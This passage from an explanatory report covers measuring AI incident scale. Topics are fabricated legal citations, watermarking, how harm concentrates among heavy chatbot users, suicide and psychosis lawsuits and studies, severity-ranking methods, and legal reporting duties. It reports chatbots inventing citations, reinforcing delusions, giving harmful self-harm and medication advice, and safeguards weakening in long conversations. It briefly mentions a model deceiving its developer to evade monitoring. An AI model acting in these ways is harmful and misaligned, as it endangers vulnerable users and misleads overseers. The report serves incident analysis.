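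Coverage also depends on access to court records. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted the entries in October and found that 1,492 of 2,184 (68%) were American. That share reflects how easy American cases are to find as well as how often they occur. In England and Wales, where the authorities publish no figures, Guardian journalists found at least 25 cases from 2026, according to CNews' *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee had reached 100 entries for the whole UK by late October, but his count covers several years and includes suspected and disputed cases. He also warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that the entries aren't necessarily unique judgments.

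Here too, the same filings would sound much worse if an article counted errors instead of cases. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lists 18 faults. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

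A developer can rarely use these records to count the cases that involved its own model. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found only 117 that name an AI tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 14 mention Claude. Dividing the other 470 cases in the same proportions would require assuming that lawyers are equally willing to name every tool and that judges are equally likely to ask about each one.

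### Whether the number is falling

Robert reports that the database had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Late entries may explain part of the decline. The four figures add up to 1,390 of the 2,334 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026. But the database had only about 712 cases on December 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin added more than 200 older decisions after the year ended, increasing the pre-2026 total by about a third. The third-quarter figure will probably rise as well. A fair comparison would count only the cases he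 found within, say, 60 days of the end of each quarter.

Evidence from the models themselves is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and checked every case they cited. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document. The newest model tested was from late 2025, so Charlotin could still be right about the models people used in 2026.

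### Searching documents that nobody has challenged

Checking documents whether or not anyone has complained about them would give a better estimate. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for scientific papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched several academic databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and tracked the share they couldn't match.

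Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the earlier rate as a baseline:

invented references ≈ references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models)

This method subtracts a background rate, as an investigator does in a replay. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computing papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. The estimate for all four collections in 2025 was 146,932 invented references, assuming the trends to August lasted all year. Most affected papers contained only a few.

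The method can't identify which unmatched references a model invented, and it would overcount if something else had made real references harder to match after 2022. However, the excess was larger in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use. The method would also undercount, because it misses real titles attached to false claims.

Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In 2,241 biology preprints that they traced to a journal, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. Counting only the papers that editors caught would have missed most of these references.

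A similar study of court filings is possible, at least in part. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers software that can check all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that this check can catch a nonexistent case but not a real one cited for a point it doesn't support. US federal filings are in one central system, but most cases are in state courts, so the study would produce a rate only for federal courts.

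Using an AI agent to look for subtler errors would create many false alarms. The best agent in Liu and colleagues' tests, built on GPT-5, had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%, which implies a precision of about 41%. About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained planted errors. Precision would be lower in ordinary filings, where errors are presumably rarer. Running the same agent on briefs from before 2022 would give a baseline to subtract.

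### Watermarks and provenance metadata

A watermark could help find copies that no customer has reported. In one common design for text, the model slightly favors certain words according to a secret key. Someone with the key can test whether a passage contains more of those words than chance would produce.

Suppose ordinary text contains 50% favored words and watermarked text contains 60%. A 200-word passage with 120 favored words is probably watermarked, because ordinary text would contain at least that many only about 0.3% of the time. A 25-word passage with 15 favored words is also at 60%, but it is weak evidence because ordinary text would contain at least 15 about 21% of the time. The bad advice in the invented incident might be a single sentence, which would also be too short to give strong evidence.

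Even a false-match rate of 0.3% is too high for a search of the web, since a million human-written pages would produce about 3,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more of the short passages.

A strong watermark match is evidence that a model using that key wrote much of the passage. It doesn't show what the user asked, whether the advice was wrong, or which version of the model wrote it, unless the developer changed the key between versions. The lack of a match is very weak evidence that the model didn't write the passage, because paraphrasing or translating a reply can remove the watermark. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, may also be able to switch the watermark off.

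Provenance metadata is a record attached to an image, video or document that names the tool that made it and lists later edits. C2PA, an industry standard, adds a digital signature so that others can detect tampering. The signature confirms who signed the record, but the content may still be false or harmful. A screenshot does not keep the record, and many websites remove it when they process an upload. A sentence pasted into a legal brief has no such record to begin with.

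A count of marked copies is therefore a minimum, but the investigator can use capture-recapture to estimate how many copies it misses, as with user reports. Suppose customers have helped trace 50 published copies of the invented bad advice, and the watermark is detectable in 20 of them, or 40%. If a wider search finds 80 marked copies, all genuine, the total would be about 80 ÷ 0.4, or 200. This assumes people edited the traced copies about as heavily as the others, which is doubtful if the traced copies came mostly from apps that repost replies unchanged.

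### From copies to views and installations

The number of copies doesn't show how many people encountered them. Suppose those 200 copies have 900,000 views in total, but 850,000 are of one newspaper's post warning readers about the advice. The other 199 copies have 50,000 views. If each viewer saw them 2.5 times on average, those copies reached about 20,000 people. Adding the 900,000 views to the 32,500 occurrences would mix two units, and most of the total would be views of a warning.

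Platforms differ in how long a post must be on screen to count as a view, and some views come from automated programs. The view count can also keep growing after a post is taken down, since the file itself may remain available, as happened with some of Grok's images.

For software, installations are the equivalent of views. If an agent writes one faulty function into a shared code library and 2,000 programs install that version, that counts as one occurrence and 2,000 installations, though some of those programs may never use the function. Downloads are a less reliable measure because security scanners and backup servers download packages automatically. Anthropic's figure of 15 is more informative than a download count because it covers systems that ran the package. But a system can be one person's laptop or a server that thousands of people depend on, so the number of people affected can't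 be determined from that figure.

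## Measuring how harm concentrates in a few users

The 32,600 occurrences in the hypothetical medication incident could be 32,600 people who each got the bad advice once, or 1,000 people who each got it about 33 times. The rate is 0.125% of exposed conversations in both cases. The company needs to send a short warning to many people in the first case, but it should probably phone the people affected in the second.

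Suppose the occurrences actually fall on 20,000 users, like this:

| Users | Number | Occurrences | Average per user | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most affected 1% | 200 | 4,000 | 20 | 12% |
| Next 4% | 800 | 5,780 | 7.2 | 18% |
| Other 95% | 19,000 | 22,820 | 1.2 | 70% |
| All | 20,000 | 32,600 | 1.6 | 100% |

The top 5% of affected users, or 1,000 users, account for 9,780 occurrences, which is 30% of the total. They average about 9.8 occurrences each, so the overall average of 1.6 describes them very poorly, though it is fair for most of the other affected users.

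"Top 5%" also needs a denominator, which here is the number of users who got the advice. If 10 million people had the 26 million exposed conversations, the 20,000 users who got the advice are 0.2% of them, so the top 5% of all exposed users account for every occurrence.

### Counting by user

A random sample of conversations hides this pattern. A 1% sample would contain about 326 occurrences, but only about half a dozen users would appear in it more than once, so nearly every affected user would seem to have received the advice just once.

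The investigator should sample users instead and keep all of each user's conversations. In the invented incident, 1% of the exposed users is 100,000 people, and the classifier would have flagged about 1,040 of their conversations, few enough for reviewers to read them all. Because the classifier misses a fifth of occurrences, reviewers should also read the unflagged conversations of anyone with a confirmed case. The sample would include only about 10 of the 1,000 most affected users, too few to tell whether the top 5% account for 20% of occurrences or 40%. Sampling more of the users with several flags, and weighting the results to compensate, would narrow that range.

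Counting raw flags overstates how many heavy users are affected. At a specificity of 99.7%, a user with 100 harmless conversations would have a 26% chance of at least one false flag.

Some groups need their own rates. Suppose 2,000 exposed users mentioned an epilepsy drug and the model told 200 of them to stop taking it. That is 10% of the group, compared with 0.2% of all exposed users. The same reply is also more dangerous to them than to other users, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures. A group can be vulnerable because it gets harmful replies more often, because each one does more damage, or both.

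The investigator should identify these groups from conversations before the exposure window. Otherwise, someone who became distressed because of the faulty replies would count as already vulnerable. Earlier chats won't identify everyone at risk, though. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his parents, Mathias had no history of mental illness and used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years. They allege that the harmful conversations began in January 2026, three months before he died by suicide.

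### Emotional use of ChatGPT

The most detailed published evidence on concentration comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant calling someone by a pet name. They compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

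Power users triggered every classifier more often, in some cases more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then looked at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of conversations.

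These are emotional cues, many of them harmless, and the 6,000 were already extreme users. The study therefore shows strong concentration within a small group, but not what share of the cues comes from the top 1% of all ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in an average or a sample of the whole platform, and this applies to incidents too.

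The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

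The 981 participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28. People who used it more ended up lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting levels.

But Fang and colleagues didn't randomize how much time people spent with the chatbot, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused these changes. People who socialized less at the start also tended to use the chatbot more. The association was modest too. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in socializing, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also can't separate the average effect of using one from the effect of a holiday or a change of season.

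Randomization did help test whether voice itself makes conversations more emotional. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. When users were randomly assigned to voice, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that they showed more emotional cues. They suggest that people who want emotional engagement choose voice. An investigator who finds that bad replies cluster in one feature should therefore check who uses it before concluding that the feature causes them.

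### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or how long a conversation has to be before it does.

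Simply comparing long and short conversations can't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, because longer conversations have more chances to include a bad reply. If every reply has a 0.1% chance of being bad, 1% of 10-reply conversations will contain a bad one, and so will 18% of 200-reply conversations. Classifier errors accumulate in the same way. Phang and colleagues note that flagging a whole conversation whenever one message is flagged produces more false positives in long conversations.

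The useful measure is the rate per reply at each position:

rate at position *n* = bad replies at position *n* ÷ all replies at position *n*

If 0.1% of replies 1 to 10 and 0.5% of replies 191 to 200 are harmful, either the model gets worse as conversations get longer or people who continue that long ask riskier questions. To distinguish between these explanations, the investigator can replay late messages with their full history and again with only a short, neutral summary of the facts. A higher rate with the full history would show that the history affects the replies.

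Some harm develops over more than one conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

### The counts in Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits have produced unusually detailed counts for individual users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

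None of these figures counts bad replies. A reply that recommends a crisis line also mentions suicide, so someone would have to read ChatGPT's replies against written criteria to find the bad ones. The number of flags also depends on the threshold, and for this user the highest flag count is 16 times the lowest.

The family also alleges that his use escalated. Orlins writes in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that the teenager went from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April, while the share about self-harm rose tenfold. If both figures are right, the daily number of chats about self-harm rose roughly a hundredfold.

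OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product and said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing".

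The 1,275 mentions and the 100 referrals could both be accurate. Each side has counted the messages that help its case, and outsiders can't check either figure because the logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, according to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side. News coverage has not reported a trial or a ruling on these claims. Other families have sued, and Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the California courts consolidated one related case with a dozen others.

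### From occurrence to harm

Signs of harm inside a chat give only a minimum estimate of harm, so evidence about outcomes has to come from elsewhere, and there isn't much of it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found 119 articles, but they include conceptual papers, tests with written scenarios and correlational studies.

Danish researchers searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings suggested by ChatGPT. The search found 126 patients, and two researchers judged that the notes on 38 of them were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive,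 such as learning about their illness.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but the Danish team warns against reading its results as a rate, because clinicians did not systematically ask patients about chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* calls the cases "only the tip of the iceberg" and reports a clear increase over time in such notes. More harm could explain the increase, but so could more chatbot use or more clinicians asking about it.

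Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care since December 2022, they found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.009% to 0.019%. The Danish rate for delusions alone was 0.020%, so the two results are closer than the studies' main figures suggest.

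Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, one of which is 0.01% of messages. The match means very little because the 0.013% is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figure is a share of messages. The denominator for the 0.013% also includes everyone who received mental health care, although only patients with a psychosis diagnosis could count as cases. The rate among patients with psychosis must be higher, but Bergson and colleagues don't give it.

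Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* surveyed the blog's readers about people they know to estimate the rate of AI psychosis. lennxa's *In search of AI psychosis* reports that the survey had 4,156 respondents and produced an estimate of 1 case per 10,000 people a year under a loose definition and 1 per 100,000 under a strict one. Asking about friends and family makes a rare condition easier to find. But if each respondent knew 100 people well, the survey covered about 416,000 people, and the strict estimate would correspond to only about four cases a year. The blog's readers also have friends who are not typical of the population, and families often hide mental illness.

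A lawsuit can connect specific replies to an injury, and one filed in 2026 closely resembles the invented incident. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule that took her off her seizure medication over about 25 days. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the complaint says that the medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and that the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model that has since been discontinued. It had not yet answered in court.

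If the allegations are true, this one user would account for weeks of bad advice and a death. But people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication, so establishing the cause would still require expert evidence. The number of lawsuits also can't give a rate, because a family has to find the chats, suspect a connection and hire a lawyer before a case exists.

The cause of harm can be unclear even when doctors see both the patient and the chats. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping, and either could have contributed to her confusion.

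Linking many patients' chats to their medical histories would give stronger evidence than any of these sources alone. UCSF (2026) describes a planned study with Stanford that would do this for people with mental illness. Studies that include only people already known to be ill can show what the chatbot told them, but not how many users became ill. For example, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced delusions.

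### Comparing observed harm with expected harm

Some of the people who received bad advice would have fallen ill anyway. An observed-against-expected comparison estimates how many:

expected cases = people × background rate × time

excess cases = observed cases − expected cases

Suppose hospital records show that 60 of the 20,000 affected users in the invented incident had a stroke or serious seizure within a month. The expected number is 40, based on similar patients who never received the advice. The excess is 20 people (95% interval 6 to 37), or 0.1% of those affected.

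The excess may also be concentrated:

| Affected users | Observed | Expected | Excess | 95% interval for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most affected 1,000 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 5 to 22 |
| Other 19,000 | 42 | 34 | 8 | −4 to 23 |

The advice adds a risk of 1.2% in the first group and 0.04% in the second, so the average of 0.1% is accurate for neither group. The data for the 19,000 people in the second group are also compatible with no added risk. The expected numbers for each group must come from comparable patients. People who ask about their medication every day may be sicker than those who ask once, and using one background rate for everyone would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the chatbot.

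The comparison fails if it includes everyone exposed. If 5,000 of the 10 million exposed users would normally have a stroke or serious seizure in a month, chance alone would move that number by about 140 in either direction, so 20 extra cases would be undetectable.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Estimates for the general population vary, but about 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, and roughly 1 in 250 have one at any time. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 resembled the general population, about 3.2 million would already have a psychotic disorder, and about 213,000 would develop one in a year, or 4,100 a week, even if the product had no effect. OpenAI's figure implies roughly 560,000 users, which is fewer than 3.2 million, although many people who are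 ill won't show it in a chat that week.

The published rates may therefore reflect those in the general population. OpenAI writes that emotional distress exists in all human societies and that more users will bring more of it into conversations. The blogger Masley makes the same argument about reports of "spiritual delusions", which multiplied in spring 2025, around the time ChatGPT's user base doubled. Twice as many users can explain twice as many reports, but if reports rose fivefold, something else must have changed too, such as publicity or the model.

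On the other reading, the rates identify a group whose illness the product can worsen, whatever caused it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and intensive use interact with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. Bergson and colleagues' cases fit this idea. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new ones in only three, who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

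Both readings can be true, since the first is about where the distressed users came from and the second is about what happens to them afterward. OpenAI's percentages support the first reasonably well but provide little evidence about the second, because they don't measure how individual users change over time. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that clinical reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but can't establish that it causes or worsens psychosis. A good test of the second reading would compare relapses among similar patients who happened to get different versions of a model.

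Developers hold much of the data needed for such a test and choose what to release. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI, has warned that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*).

### Privacy and linking one person's conversations

To count occurrences per user, someone has to link a person's conversations, which is exactly what many privacy protections are designed to prevent.

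Phang and colleagues found a partial solution. They ran classifiers automatically and attached the labels to internal user identifiers, without reading the conversations or storing them for the study. This let them follow power users over time, but nobody could check a surprising label by reading the chat. The labels are also sensitive even without the conversations. A list of accounts that often show signs of emotional dependence would interest advertisers and insurers, and a court could demand it.

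In the invented incident, the company could replace account numbers with random codes, keep only the date and label of each conversation, and publish a table like the one at the start of this section. Analysts would not need to know who the users were. But to warn the 1,000 most affected users, the company must be able to turn the codes back into account numbers. A separate team could hold the key and destroy it after the warnings are sent.

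People in small groups need further protection when results are published. The Danish researchers gave no exact number for any type of harm with fewer than five patients, because readers might have identified those patients. This rule protects patients, but it can also hide a rare, severe harm.

Linking chats could also improve how the assistant responds. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Mathias Habib's mother argues that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her. Some parents would want that warning, but a teenager who expected one might stop telling the chatbot anything, which would leave both the company and its investigators with fewer warning signs.

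## Ranking a rare severe behavior against a common mild one

Suppose the invented assistant has a second fault. Behavior A garbles 4,000,000 replies, for instance by putting a stray foreign word in an English sentence. Behavior B is the medication advice, which occurred 32,600 times. The team must decide which fault gets its best engineers and the next emergency release.

### Multiplying count by severity

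The simplest rule gives each occurrence a severity weight and ranks behaviors by the product:

priority = occurrences × severity weight

If each occurrence of A has a weight of 1, B ranks first when each occurrence of B has a weight above 4,000,000 ÷ 32,600, or about 123. Small errors in the classifier's specificity could put B's count anywhere from 16,300 to 48,900, so this break-even threshold could be anywhere from 245 down to 82.

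The logs don't determine the weight, because how much worse one kind of reply is than another is a value judgment. The threshold at least makes that judgment explicit. Few managers would want to publicly defend putting A first, because it implies that telling a patient to stop a heart medication is no worse than garbling 123 replies.

Data on outcomes can make the judgment easier. If each garbled reply wastes ten seconds, A wasted about 11,100 hours of users' time. In the invented hospital records, B led to 20 extra strokes or serious seizures. B therefore ranks first if one such stroke or seizure is worse than about 560 hours, or 23 days, of lost time. The number of extra cases could be anywhere from 6 to 37, so the threshold could be anywhere from 77 days down to about 12.

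The weight has to match the unit being counted. The threshold of 123 applies to pieces of advice, most of which injured nobody. The threshold for injuries is 4,000,000 ÷ 20, or 200,000. If the team gives B a weight of 10,000 without specifying the unit, B comes out ahead by about 80 to 1 when the weight is applied to the 32,600 pieces of advice, but A comes out ahead by 20 to 1 when it is applied to the 20 injuries.

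### Severity gates

Under a severity gate, any incident with a suspected death or serious injury gets an emergency response, regardless of the number of cases, and everything else goes into the ordinary queue. B would get an emergency response after its first credible case, while A would not get one even after 400 million garbled replies. The team can apply this rule on the first afternoon, when they know only the exposure figure.

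OpenAI's commitment to block launches over problems such as deception, made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, is a similar gate.

A gate can't rank two incidents that both pass it. It also depends on someone connecting the injury to the chat, which may take months. The team should therefore count a reply as passing the gate if it could plausibly kill someone, without waiting for a death. But the team can't treat every illness among users as a suspected case, since thousands of the people exposed to the invented update would have had a stroke or serious seizure that month anyway. A reasonable standard for a suspected case is a logged reply that recommended the step the patient then took.

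### Risk matrices and failure-mode scores

A risk matrix is a grid of frequency levels against severity levels, with a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. In a version adapted from the UK's National Health Service, B's rate of 0.125% of exposed conversations falls in the "medium" frequency band, which starts at 0.1%. If B's true count were 16,300, the rate would be 0.063% and the band would be "low". The uncertainty in the estimate is enough to move B into another cell.

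Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Most seriously, he argued that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, because its rankings can be worse than random.

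*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, which can be shown on a grid with two levels on each side. In the example, frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75, both scales run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is high. A hazard is rated medium if one of its two values is high, and low if neither is.

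| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The lower-rated hazard is four times as large as the higher-rated one. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium is smaller than every hazard rated low.

Incident teams should expect this pattern, since developers try hardest to remove severe faults before launch, and those that remain are mostly rare. Vatanpour and colleagues make the same point about risk management generally. They tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, whose frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, and errors appeared only after the researchers added artificial hazards. They concluded that the practical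 problem was limited and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. The test was fairly weak, though, because the real data contained no high risks.

A different limitation matters more for A. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard's warning against adding up risks in a matrix, so many low risks can't be combined into a medium one. Four million garbled replies therefore stay in the lowest severity row, however much time they waste in total.

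Manufacturers often use failure mode and effects analysis instead. Engineers score each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. Suppose A gets 2 × 9 × 2 = 36 and B gets 10 × 3 × 8 = 240, so B ranks first. If another engineer thinks the new classifier makes B easy to detect and lowers that score from 8 to 1, B falls to 30 and A ranks first, although B's advice is as dangerous as before. The scores also compress severity, because a 10 counts only five times as much as a 2, far less than the break-even weight of 123. The car industry's 2019 handbook for the method replaced the multiplied score with a table that gives priority to severity.

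### Error budgets

Site reliability engineers often use an error budget, the number of failures a service may have in a period, to decide what to fix. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a system that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% success, which allows 250 errors a day. Developers can keep releasing new versions until the budget is used up, and then releases stop while engineers work on reliability.

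Suppose the invented assistant writes 4.5 billion replies a quarter and has a target of 99.9% good replies, so its budget is 4.5 million bad replies. A uses 89% of that budget and B uses 0.7%. If B were the only fault that quarter, the team would have no reason under this budget to stop releasing updates.

Error budgets count all failures equally because they are meant to settle disagreements between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. A single success rate from a monitoring system is hard for either side to dispute. Google acknowledges that requests are not all equal, but considers the overall rate a reasonable approximation in many cases. This is probably true for web search, where a failure usually means only that someone has to search again.

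The same chapter describes two bugs in a contacts app that could produce the same number of errors but call for different responses. If the app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers should fix it promptly. If it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down during debugging.

A team can keep the method by giving dangerous replies their own budget. At one per million replies, the invented assistant would be allowed 4,500 dangerous replies a quarter, and B would have used more than seven times that. The general budget is 1,000 times as large, so the team has in effect chosen a severity weight of 1,000. The team also chose that weight before the incident, when nobody knew whose project a high weight would delay.

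### Reversibility, growth and consent

Some rules add factors that neither a count nor a severity score captures well.

Reversibility is a reason to rank B higher, because a user can regenerate a garbled reply but nobody can undo a stroke. How reversible a fault is also depends on the product. A garbled word in a chat is easy to correct, but a garbled command from an agent might delete a customer's files.

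Growth can matter more than the current count. If B doubled every week while A stayed level, B would catch up with A in about seven weeks, because seven doublings multiply a number by 128. The team first has to find out why a count is growing. B rose tenfold between day 1 and day 2 of the invented incident because the update went from 10% of traffic to all of it. That kind of growth stops when the rollout is complete, but people can keep copying and reposting a harmful reply after that.

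It also matters whether the victim chose the risk. A volunteer testing an early version has agreed to accept some strange replies, but a patient using the ordinary product never agreed to dangerous ones. Many of the women whose photos Grok altered had not used it.

Factors such as reversibility work better as tiebreakers than as extra multipliers. A severity score for strokes already reflects that the damage is often permanent, so multiplying it by a reversibility score would count that permanence twice.

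### What triggers a legal duty to report

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems.

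The EU's general-purpose AI code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has similar triggers for developers of the most advanced models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at developers of frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

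| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | What they ask about scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Severity, with a shorter deadline for breaches that spread across countries | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No count in Article 73, but the draft form has a box for users affected |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Severity | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The victim or affected group, and any related data on near misses |
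| California SB 53 | Severity and number of victims for catastrophic risks; severity or the model's conduct for other incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No count |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost the same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No count |
| OECD framework | Creates no duty to report | None | Severity of the impact and type of harm |

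Frequency alone triggers none of these duties, so the team would not have to report A. It might have to report B, because under the EU code one case of serious harm to someone's health is enough to require a report. If similar incidents followed, the developer could add them to the first report.

A general chat assistant may not count as high-risk under the AI Act. If B appeared in an AI system that was legally a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules for injuries. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance has a similar exception for critical infrastructure.

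SB 53 probably would not cover B. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Serious injuries count, although an analysis by the California State Assembly mentions only "more than 50 deaths". B's 20 extra strokes and seizures fall below the threshold. Even 500 probably wouldn't qualify, because the model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded control.

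Other parts of the same law have no minimum number of victims. A single injury is enough if it results from stolen model weights or loss of control of the model. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody was hurt.

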